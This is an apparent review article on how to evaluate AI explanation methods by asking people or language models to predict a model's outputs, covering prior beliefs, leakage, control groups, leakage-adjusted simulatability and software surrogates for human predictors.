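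The scores without explanations are suspiciously low. A reader who always gave the right answer would match the strong model about 75 per cent of the time, but these workers matched it only 45 per cent of the time and gave the right answer no more often than that. With highlighting, people gave the right answer on more than 80 per cent of the original passages. Much of the apparent benefit could come from the highlights showing people where to find the answer, which is a form of leakage. González and colleagues argue that people who see ten highlighted words still have something to work out.

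Even a solid reversal wouldn't show that prior beliefs caused it, because the explanations changed along with the model. Gradients may have highlighted the repeated word more clearly in the odd model, which would help even a reader with no prior beliefs about the answer.

### Choosing the better of two models

González and colleagues found a much larger gap in a different task. They showed 48 people the highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better. One was always the strong model, and the other was either the odd model or a medium one, a smaller network that scored about 20 points lower than the strong model on a 100-point accuracy scale.

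| Comparison | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or odd | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Strong or medium | 0.85 | 0.52 |

For the odd model, the difference between the methods was not significant. For the medium model, people shown integrated gradients chose correctly about half the time, as they would by guessing. Irrelevant highlighted words may explain this. People complained about them in half of the comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15 per cent of the comments on gradients.

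Each score again comes from only about a dozen people, but a gap of 33 points is hard to attribute to chance. The gap supports the claim that an easy comparison can hide a difference between methods. But the task didn't test prediction, and people could choose well just by picking the model whose highlights looked sensible. Integrated gradients might have reflected the models more faithfully, as González and colleagues acknowledge, and an engineer might have made better use of them.

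### Does the best method depend on the task?

Hase and Bansal compared five methods on the film reviews and on census records, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One was LIME. Another, Anchor, looks for a few words or facts that, if unchanged, nearly guarantee the model's output. Prototype shows the most similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output. Composite combines all four.

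They tested 32 students in person, each with one method at a time, and collected 2,166 predictions. In the forward tests, students studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples with explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual tests also compared predictions before and after the explanations. The table gives the change in match rate in percentage points, with the same predictions grouped once by data and once by type of test.

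| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME ranks first on the census records and in forward prediction, Composite on the film reviews, and Prototype in counterfactual prediction. But the margins of error are between 8 and 13 points either way, so most of this ordering could be due to chance. Only LIME's gain on the census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype's gain in counterfactual prediction (p = 0.032) are significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for 20 comparisons. Prototype is also a separate model, so students who saw its explanations were predicting a different model from everyone else.

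A method can suit one kind of test for reasons unrelated to what people believe. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied and couldn't help anyone see that the label would change to negative. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype may have helped only in the counterfactual tests because its explanations work best when people see them next to the input.

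For images, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger comparison, with 1,150 online participants and about 30 people per condition. Participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new ones, over three rounds. They saw explanations only while studying. The researchers tested six methods on three tasks:

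- Huskies and wolves. The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and half of the examples were errors.
- Leaves from two plant families that a non-expert can't tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, again with half of the examples wrong.

The table shows the match rate with each method divided by the match rate without explanations, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means no benefit.

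| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer of the network) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hides parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
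| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people predict how a classifier would label huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had studied its maps were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen none. Gradients were among the worst methods on that task and among the best on leaves, which Colin and colleagues call surprising. The change in ranking exaggerates the difference, because five of the six methods scored within 0.03 of one another on leaves.

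No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts did. If the ears matter for both species, highlighting them doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their length or their shape. The highlighted regions of the two foxes were in fact very similar by an automatic measure. The Bayesian theory of saliency maps also predicts that such maps won't help, as with the two breeds of terrier.

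A standard test of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels, didn't identify the useful methods either. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful to people.

### Has anyone replicated the reversal?

The reversal that González and colleagues report seems to have no published replication. The image study comes closest because it includes both gradients and integrated gradients, but its results go in the opposite direction. The husky classifier follows a rule that few people would expect, so gradients should have done better there if they suit models that depart from people's beliefs. Integrated gradients did better instead, by 1.15 to 1.06, although the two were level by the last round. The comparison is loose because the image study used photographs rather than text, and its participants had to predict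 without seeing the explanations.

Yang and colleagues' experiment on 89 photographs supports the weaker claim that an explanation helps more when people's expectations are wrong. It compared one kind of map with no map, so it can't show that the ranking of two methods would change. A ranking can clearly depend on the model and the task, but there is little evidence that readers' beliefs are the reason.

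### Do people's ratings identify useful explanations?

People can rate an explanation highly even if it hardly helps them predict what a model will do, though ratings would be much easier to collect than predictions. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data, but Composite barely improved predictions on the census records.

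Individual ratings weren't clearly related to correct predictions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on the film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the census records. These ranges are consistent with no relation, but also with a useful one, since a gain of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings.

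In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short texts. Earlier texts from the same process had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. In a counterfactual prediction test, language models standing in for human readers judged whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the input. They were right 58 per cent of the time with the text and 53 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

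In three of the other tests, readers judged how large a forecast's error was, and the text made no significant difference there either. One of these tests included texts written for a different forecast, and readers did about as well with those as with the right ones. In the last test, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs so that the forecasts became unreliable. Readers noticed 30 per cent of these cases without the text but only 15 per cent with the text, which explained the misleading forecast as if it made sense.

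This is good evidence that a highly rated text can do harm, at least to these software readers. It is weaker evidence on whether ratings are informative, because every text came from the same highly rated process and there were no poorly rated ones to compare them with. The estimates for the other tests are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Do prediction tests forecast real decisions?

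Someone who uses an AI at work normally wants to make a good decision, not to predict the AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these two tasks using a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

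In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing a meal's true fat content and an explanation. In another, 65 people judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate when predicting the AI | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| People who preferred this AI after predicting it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 0.78 | 0.81 |
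| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| People who preferred this AI after deciding | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people making their own decisions were better at resisting the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed similar meals. Preferences reversed between the tasks, and the people making decisions preferred the explanation that left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

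The researchers think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can make a decision by just accepting that answer. A study in which eleven people thought aloud while making decisions gives this some support. Talking presumably made them pay attention, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the prediction test had.

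The prediction test was partly right. Overall accuracy in the decision task didn't differ significantly between the two explanations either, because the AI was wrong in only a quarter of the cases. But the test didn't predict how people would handle the AI's mistakes, which often matters most.

Prior beliefs can affect real decisions too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model to judge who was at risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. Wan and colleagues argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones. If so, a method that happens to leave out these features could lead to better decisions than a more faithful method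 that includes them.

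## How can a study separate understanding from prior belief?

Suppose that readers' own answers equal a model's outputs on 80 of 100 questions. Some readers see explanations from method A and others from method B, and both groups predict the model's outputs:

| Readers | Matches where they and the model agree (80) | Matches where they differ (20) | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy their own answers | 80 | 0 | 80% |
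| Method A | 78 | 4 | 82% |
| Method B | 70 | 12 | 82% |

The two methods have the same match rate, which is barely higher than the rate for copying. But readers with method B correctly predicted 12 of the 20 outputs that differed from their own answers, compared with only 4 for readers with method A.

The split needs both columns, the questions where the model disagrees with the reader and those where it agrees. If every question has two possible answers, someone who always predicts the opposite of their own answer gets all 20 of the disagreements right and everything else wrong. Readers with method B departed from their own answers 22 times and were right 12 times. If they had picked those 22 questions at random, they would have been right only about 4 times, and the match rate would have dropped to 67 per cent. So readers with method B learned something about where the model differs from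 them. Readers with method A did too (4 of their 6 departures were right), but about far fewer cases.

To separate understanding from prior belief, a researcher has to know how participants would answer the questions themselves. Many studies use the official answers instead, which works only if participants know them. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that three of them gave the official answer to only 70 to 72 per cent of the questions in two standard datasets. Asking participants directly is better, but it takes time, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to predict that the model will give a different one.

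### Comparing with people who see no explanation

A group that sees no explanations shows how well people can predict the model's output from the input and their own beliefs. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) recommends ranking this group alongside the explanation methods.

The comparison can test separate groups or test the same people twice. Hase and Bansal tested each student twice, so differences between students couldn't affect the result, but the students had more practice by the second round. González and colleagues criticise the fixed order. Reversing it for half the students wouldn't help much, because people can't forget explanations they have seen. Separate groups avoid the problem but need more participants.

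This control measures the total benefit of an explanation. It can't tell methods A and B apart, since both gain two points over copying.

### Making the reader's own answer useless

Hase and Bansal balanced their inputs so that the model got half of them wrong, which stops people from predicting it well just by giving the correct answer. But people and models can make the same mistakes, so balancing removes less of the effect of prior belief than it seems to. Poché and colleagues also balanced their inputs, but used language models instead of people to make the predictions. On several datasets, one of these predictors scored above 70 per cent with no explanations and no examples of the model's behaviour. It must have matched at least 40 per cent of the model's errors just by doing the task itself. A person who tends to make the same mistakes as the model would have the same advantage.

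A study can use a model that behaves oddly, like the one González and colleagues trained to pick out the last word of the question. Readers' own answers are then almost useless for predicting the model's output on any input. But nobody would deploy such a model, and an explanation method that exposes one crude rule may not help with the subtler faults of a good model.

Distractor sentences let a researcher keep the good model and change only the inputs, but they work only when they fool the model. The strong model in the same study scored 0.79 on the original passages and 0.66 with distractors, on a scale where 1 means its answers overlap perfectly with the true ones. It still answered most questions more or less correctly, so people could still predict its answers to those questions by giving the true answer. Separately scoring the questions where the distractor changed the model's answer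 would fix this, but it would leave a smaller sample.

### Recipes for aliens

Researchers can also invent a subject about which nobody has any beliefs. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to apply rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens. One rule recommends spices, or vegetables with grains, for an alien that is calm, or nodding in sunny weather. Every question was about a new alien, so people couldn't carry over what they had learned from the last one. They were given a list of which foods counted as grains, in case some knew more about food than others. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had introduced the aliens to keep people's knowledge and tastes out of the answers.

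The results for meals and medicines were very similar, although the researchers designed the meal task to feel trivial and the medicine task to feel serious. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one task, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. This suggests that the topic had little influence on the answers, as the researchers intended.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, used models with no real-world subject, whose inputs were numbers called a, b and c. A thousand people worked through the calculations of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and a very small neural network. They then predicted each model's answer after one input changed slightly. Among the 930 who said they had really tried and passed a simple addition test, 77 per cent were right about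 the tree, 62 per cent about the regression and 54 per cent about the network. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Some people needed more than half an hour for the network's first calculation.

Slack and colleagues concede that such data can't show how well people understand a model in the field where it will be used. Lage and colleagues' alien tasks have the same drawback. Lage and colleagues also wrote the rules by hand, so they didn't test any method for explaining a trained model. They kept only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so their results apply to people who could already do the task.

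A more basic problem is that people have no prior beliefs about an invented subject for an explanation to overcome. An explanation of the barn photograph must get people to predict "Flagpole" when they can see a barn, but they have no opinion about what a calm alien eats. A high score therefore shows that people can follow an explanation, but they might not follow one that contradicts their own judgement. Neither study measured this difference, which researchers could do by giving one group rules about aliens and another group the same rules about people, with some recommendations that go against common sense.

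### Feedback, pay and time

Telling people whether they predicted a model's answer correctly gives them a chance to notice that the model doesn't answer as they would. People can learn to predict a model from this feedback alone, so a group without explanations needs the same feedback, as in the study by González and colleagues. Such a test doesn't show what an explanation does for someone who never finds out whether their predictions were right.

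Participants also need a reason to reconsider their first answer. González and colleagues paid $5.25 for about 20 minutes' work, and suggest that future studies use pay to encourage accuracy and analytical thinking. Removing time limits may not help much by itself, because workers who earn a fixed amount per task still earn more per hour by hurrying. Slack and colleagues promised to pay participants even if they admitted they hadn't tried, so careless participants had no financial reason to lie.

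Telling people to put accuracy before speed can also hide a difference between explanations if a study records only whether answers are right. When Lage and colleagues gave this instruction, each extra term that the rules defined added about six seconds to a correct answer but had no clear effect on accuracy.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

None of these controls stops a reader from copying the answer out of the explanation. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the options include "exhaustion". The explanation is that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted", so a reader can choose that answer without seeing the question.

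A good explanation can leak, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85 per cent of the time for everyday-knowledge questions, and about 97 per cent of the time for the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. A researcher who discarded every leaking explanation would therefore have few left to test.

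Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) keeps the two kinds apart instead. For each case,

gain = (1 if the prediction from input and explanation is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the prediction from the input alone is right, otherwise 0).

The score gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking cases + average gain on non-leaking cases).

Suppose that 90 explanations leak the answer and 10 don't. In the leaking cases, matches rise from 60 to 90, an average gain of 0.33. In the others, they fall from 5 to 3, an average loss of 0.20. The ordinary gain across all 100 cases is 28 percentage points, but LAS is only about 7 points because it weights the two groups equally and the non-leaking explanations made predictions worse.

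Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5, as the predictor. For the everyday-knowledge questions, the results were:

| Who wrote the explanations | Match rate with explanation (%) | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People, explaining the official answers | 90.1 | +14.7 |
| A model that argued for every possible answer before a second model chose one | 88.5 | +10.3 |
| A model that wrote one explanation, which a second model used to answer | 82.2 | +3.8 |
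| A model that justified its own answer | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| A model that wrote its answer and its explanation separately | 81.1 | −7.1 |

The model that justified its own answer has the highest match rate but only the fourth-highest LAS. The margins of error on LAS are 2 to 4 points, so chance could explain its negative score but not its gap from the top two.

LAS doesn't fully remove leakage. In the leaking group, the predictor can still copy the answer, so the gain there mostly reflects how often the input alone wasn't enough to predict it. Weighting the two groups equally only stops the leaking group from dominating the score. It also makes the score noisy, because when 97 per cent of explanations leak, the remaining 3 per cent determine half of it. With three options, a predictor who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right a third of the time, and those explanations count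 as leaking. Reporting the two gains separately would at least show which group a high score comes from.

To check how well the software detected explanations that leaked the output, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 cases. They agreed with the software in 78 per cent of cases. In two-thirds of the disagreements, the researchers could name the output from the explanation alone and the software could not. Online workers rated explanations higher when they leaked the output, so a method could get good ratings partly because its explanations reveal the answer.

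Some studies replace meaningful labels with neutral ones to keep common sense out of the predictions, but this can reward explanations that reveal what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues replaced professions such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The most successful explanation of its kind was one they had invented as a check, which only named the profession behind each label.

### Should people see the explanation while they predict?

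Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids leakage by hiding the explanations while people predict. González and colleagues object that people can't see enough examples in one session to learn how a model behaves, unless the model is so accurate that it is easy to predict anyway. People who can't learn the model will fall back on their own beliefs, which the researchers were trying to exclude. González and colleagues also object that people practise under one set of conditions and are tested under another.

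González and colleagues instead kept the explanation visible and highlighted only ten words of each passage, but those words can still reveal the answer.

Hase and Bansal concede part of the objection, reporting that some of their students found it hard to remember what they had learned and weren't allowed to look back. But people can learn some models even when the explanations are later hidden. In the study by Colin and colleagues, maps of the husky classifier still helped people after the maps were removed, though that classifier followed a simple rule. In *CoAX*, by contrast, the coloured bars for the forest data helped only while people could see them.

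Hiding the explanations tests whether people have learned something that applies to new inputs, which they need before deciding where to use a model. Showing the explanations tests whether people can draw the right conclusion from them. That is worth knowing, but a system that displays an explanation usually displays its output too, so users rarely need to predict it.

Counterfactual prediction is a compromise. The explanation can stay on the screen and usually doesn't give the answer away, but it may not apply to the edited input. A simpler compromise would be to hide the explanations of the test inputs but let people look back at the explained examples. This would prevent leakage without making people memorise the examples.

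### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

A match rate treats all wrong predictions alike, which wastes information when a model has many possible outputs. In a board game with dozens of free squares, nearly everyone will fail to name the exact square a program chooses, whatever explanation they have seen. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore proposed several finer measures. One of them, Loss in Value, uses the program's own estimate of how good each move is:

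loss = value of the move the program chose − value of the move the person predicted.

A move's value is the program's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. In one position, the program's best move had a value of 0.2118 and its second-best 0.2009, so a person who predicted the second-best had a loss of 0.0109. In another position, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake had a loss of 0.0427, about four times as much. The program valued the two moves in the first position almost equally, so the person had understood its evaluation almost perfectly. If two moves have equal value and the program picks one arbitrarily, predicting the other has a loss of zero.

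In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) used the measure of that name with 69 people who watched a program play an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Thirty-four saw the original explanations and 35 saw a redesigned version. Each person predicted 17 moves over three games. The groups differed visibly on six moves when predictions were scored by Loss in Value, but on only one when they were scored as right or wrong.

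The comparison puts right-or-wrong scoring at a disadvantage because Hamid and colleagues looked for differences in box plots, which show the median and quartiles. If 55 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another are right, their box plots look identical. Comparing the percentages might have revealed more differences.

The results on the six moves are still informative. The redesigned version listed the five moves the program had rated highest on its last turn, and over a third of the people who saw this list commented that it was useful. On three of the six moves, the game had continued much as before, so the old list was a good guide. On the other three, the game had changed, but people still picked moves from the outdated list and did worse than people who had never seen a list. An average over all 17 moves could have hidden this, much as the overall match rate hides the difference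 between methods A and B.

Loss in Value doesn't separate understanding from prior belief. A strong player who predicts the move they would make themselves will have a low loss whenever the program also plays well. The study had no group without explanations and doesn't report which moves participants would have chosen themselves, so it can't show how much of the participants' success came from knowing the game.

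### Testing at the model's real error rate

The controls that make prior belief useless for predicting a model also make the test less like ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's models are wrong on fewer than a fifth of ordinary inputs, but the students in their study knew that the models were wrong on half of the test inputs, and a screening test checked that they understood this. Someone who expects a model to be wrong half the time has good reason to act on a hint of an error that they might ignore if the model were nearly always right.

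With separate scores, a researcher can recalculate the match rate for any mix of cases. For the methods in the opening example, the results are:

| Share of cases where reader and model differ | Copying one's own answer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 73.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 84.8% |

On a balanced set, method B looks far better than method A. If the model disagrees with its readers in only one case in ten, method A scores five points higher than method B, and neither beats copying. Like the break-even point for saliency maps, these figures assume that people use an explanation the same way however often the model disagrees with them.

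Researchers could check that assumption by giving a second group an ordinary mix of cases, but this takes many more predictions. To see 16 errors, a person has to judge about 84 inputs if the model is wrong 19 per cent of the time, and about 320 if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal's students judged 16 or 32 inputs per test. A small second group would give only a rough estimate for each method, but it could show whether people become much less willing to predict an error when errors are rare.

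## Can software take the place of human predictors?

Collecting hundreds of predictions from people is slow. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had ten people spend 40 hours each predicting a language model's answers. Together they covered 1,848 prompts, or 13 minutes of work per prompt. The full benchmark has 18,000 test questions. At that rate, people would need about 19,500 hours to predict the answer to every question five times, once with each of four kinds of explanation and once with none.

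Software can also repeat a test under identical conditions. A researcher can start the same program afresh for each kind of explanation, whereas people remember the kinds they have already seen. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that a program can learn from thousands of examples, while Hase and Bansal's students studied only 16 or 32. Pruthi's team also hoped to avoid people's preconceptions, which might impair their predictions.

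### Training a student model

Pruthi and colleagues call the model being explained the teacher and train a second model, the student, to imitate it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher, a classifier that is right on 93.5 per cent of film reviews, labels a set of reviews.
2. An explanation method marks the 10 per cent of words in each review that it scores highest.
3. One student trains on the reviews, the teacher's labels and the marked words. Another trains on the reviews and labels only.
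4. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new reviews, with no words marked.

The value of the explanations is the first student's match rate minus the second's. A student uses the marked words by learning either to give them more weight when it processes a review or to predict both the label and which words are marked.

Hiding the marks in the last step keeps them from giving away the label. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with a method that marked the first tenth of every positive review and the second tenth of every negative one. Anyone who saw those marks could work out the label, but they lowered one student's match rate from 91.5 to 82.8 per cent.

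Marking the words the teacher gave the most weight (its attention) helped most students more than the other methods did. Part of the gain may have come from students learning to recognise sentiment rather than the teacher's peculiarities, since a student that always gave the true sentiment would match the teacher 93.5 per cent of the time. The best student matched the teacher 96.6 per cent of the time, so it must have predicted at least about half of the teacher's errors. Without explanations, the same student matched the teacher 94.9 per cent of the time and must have predicted at least a fifth of the errors.

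Even randomly marked words can help a student model. Words marked by attention raised one simpler student's match rate from 71.1 to 78.1 per cent, but random marks raised it to 75.8 per cent. A fair test must therefore compare explanations with random ones as well as with none.

Pruthi and colleagues then gave a similar task to 30 online workers, ten for each kind of explanation. The workers studied 40 explained reviews and predicted the teacher's labels for 20 others. The teacher had mislabeled half of the reviews, so only the ranking of the explanations, not the scores, can be compared across the table's two columns.

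| Marked words | Match rate of a student trained on 1,000 reviews | Match rate of people who studied 40 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | – |
| Random | 90.6% | 75% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 68% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 69% |

People did best with random words, although no difference between the groups was statistically significant. The experiment is too small to show that people and software rank the methods differently, but it provides no evidence that they rank them alike.

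### A surrogate for human understanding?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a trained model, called an agent, as a "surrogate for human understanding". The work first appeared in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), which Sun wrote with Atanasova and Augenstein. It compares three kinds of highlighting for tasks such as checking a claim against evidence: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. A pair of phrases might link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Pairs of phrases helped the agents most.

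Sun justifies using an agent by citing Pruthi and colleagues and referring to an established positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with people did not establish such a correlation. Their software students did best with attention, but their human workers did no better with attention than with random words.

Sun's agents also resemble people less than Pruthi and colleagues' students do. Each agent has the same architecture as the model it predicts, so it may pick up patterns in the highlighting that mean nothing to a person. The agents also see the explanations during the test, which could leak the answer. Sun argues that this can't happen because highlights only repeat words from the input, but the trick of marking the first or second tenth of a review shows that the choice of words alone can reveal the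 label. Pairs of phrases may help an agent for reasons that would also apply to people, but that remains to be tested.

### Prompting a language model

Researchers can skip the training by giving a language model written instructions. *ConSim* (2025), an earlier paper with Poché as first author, divides the prompt into three phases. The predictor first reads a description of the task, sometimes with an account of how the model being predicted behaves in general. It then sees examples with that model's outputs and, in some versions, an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new examples without explanations, and its score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual outputs.

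Mills and colleagues use a similar procedure for yes/no questions with no correct answer, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. GPT-4 sees the ten most similar questions from a training set, with the model's answers and explanations, and estimates the probability that the model will answer yes to a new one. If the true probability is y and the estimate is q,

error = y × ln(y/q) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y)/(1 − q)).

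A perfect estimate has an error of 0. If the model answers yes with a probability of 0.8 and GPT-4 estimates 0.6, the error is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 when predicting one model and 0.08 when predicting another. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably reduced the error. To check that GPT-4 could use an explanation at all, Mills and colleagues had it predict an artificial model that added up scores for five phrases in each question. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.16 with one that gave the weights and most of the scores, so it can use an explanation that contains the information it needs.

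The results for the artificial model also hint that software can project as people do. Without explanations, GPT-4 predicted this model less accurately than a rule that always gave the average answer, which had an error of 0.41. It predicted the two real language models much better than that rule did. Mills and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better at learning other language models' behaviour from examples. Alternatively, GPT-4 may lean towards its own answer, which is a reasonable guide to another language model but useless for the artificial model's arbitrary formula. Recording GPT-4's own answers would help to distinguish these possibilities.

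### People and GPT-4 on the same questions

The ten people in this study worked on 375 of the questions GPT-4 had answered, and saw the same ten examples for each. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped either people or GPT-4. Mills and colleagues count this agreement as evidence for using software, but the evidence is weak, because two tests too noisy to detect a benefit would also agree.

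For hiring decisions, however, lists of influential words and the model's own justifications helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4's error was only 0.02 without explanations, so it had almost no room to improve. Because GPT-4 predicted better than people on nearly every topic, Mills and colleagues warn that a useful explanation is more likely to fail their benchmark than a useless one is to pass it.

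Other studies compare software with people more narrowly. Hase and colleagues checked only whether software and researchers agreed about which explanations leak, and in Hong and Roth's study, software gained more from self-explanations than people did. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* treats people's inferences from an explanation as the standard and judges a language model by how often its inferences match theirs. Researchers could run the same check on a sample of their own items before using software for the rest.

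### How language models bypass an explanation

Poché and colleagues show that a language model can ignore much of an explanation and do the underlying task instead. They had four fairly small language models predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted film reviews, news stories, biographies and expressions of emotion. Half of the test items were ones the classifier had got wrong.

The bypass is clearest for a set of IMDB film reviews. When the four predictors saw no examples of the classifier's labels, they gave the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time. Their predictions matched the classifier's labels in 45 to 53 per cent of cases, whether or not the prompt included explanations, which is close to the 50 per cent they would have scored by always giving the true sentiment.

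On the other datasets, the predictors often scored higher without using explanations, because they made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Across all datasets, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction in 77 to 90 per cent of cases, even when one version contained only the task description. Explanations based on concepts, such as a group of words about dentistry, typically raised the match rate by one to three percentage points for three of the predictors. Every kind of explanation tested lowered the average match rate of the fourth predictor, Llama-3.1-8B.

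The content of an explanation sometimes seemed not to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category by words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed only words that counted against that category, such as "Professor" and "Scholarship". Both had an average match rate of 71.2 per cent.

Telling the predictors to reproduce the classifier's answer, even where they would disagree, generally made their predictions worse. Poché and colleagues compare the bypass to goal neglect, a term from psychology for failing to act on an instruction. They admit their results don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently.

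Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend new or difficult tasks, in which a predictor can't rely on knowing the answer. They also recommend including many of the classifier's errors, using several predictors, and reporting the size of any gain for each. On the IMDB reviews, including more errors exposed the bypass but didn't prevent it, so the low score is still weak evidence about the explanations.

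Hiding the category names creates the leakage problem described earlier. An explanation that only named the hidden category raised the match rate by 13.8 points over no explanation. Researchers who hide the names should also test such an explanation, and distrust any method that does no better than it.

### Does software make the same mistakes as people?

A language model can score well without using the explanation by doing the task itself, and a person can do so by answering from prior belief. The score alone doesn't show whether either of them used the explanation.

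But people and software may not make the same mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues' workers matched the teacher on 68 to 75 per cent of film reviews. If the teacher got half of the 20 test reviews wrong, the workers must have predicted at least 36 to 50 per cent of its errors. Poché and colleagues' software predictors gave the true sentiment on more than 90 per cent of the IMDB reviews when they saw no examples, so they predicted fewer than 20 per cent of the errors. But the studies used different classifiers, and the workers had examples to learn from. The reviews that the teacher got wrong may also have confused the workers.

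Software is also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. People project themselves onto an AI, so a generous person and a selfish person predict different gifts from the same one, but repeated runs of one language model don't add new tastes or experiences. Using several models helps only a little, since three of Poché and colleagues' predictors agreed on about 85 per cent of their answers. CoXAM, a program that imitates human shortcuts, came close to people's average match rates but predicted their individual answers poorly.

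These tests also don't reproduce the way people misread highlighted text. People can overrate a long word because its patch of colour is larger, but Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the influential words as a list. Language models are sensitive to presentation in their own way. When Poché and colleagues put each explanation next to its example, replaced plus and minus signs with words, and asked for one prediction at a time, match rates changed significantly for nine of the ten types of prompt.

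### What researchers can test without people

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use software to find questions that are easy to answer without an explanation, and explanations that give the answer away. They can also test whether an explanation contains information that some predictor can use, by checking that the software predicts better with the real explanation than with none, and better than with a random or mismatched one. A gain doesn't show that people could find the same information, and the lack of one may only mean that the software already predicted well without the explanation.

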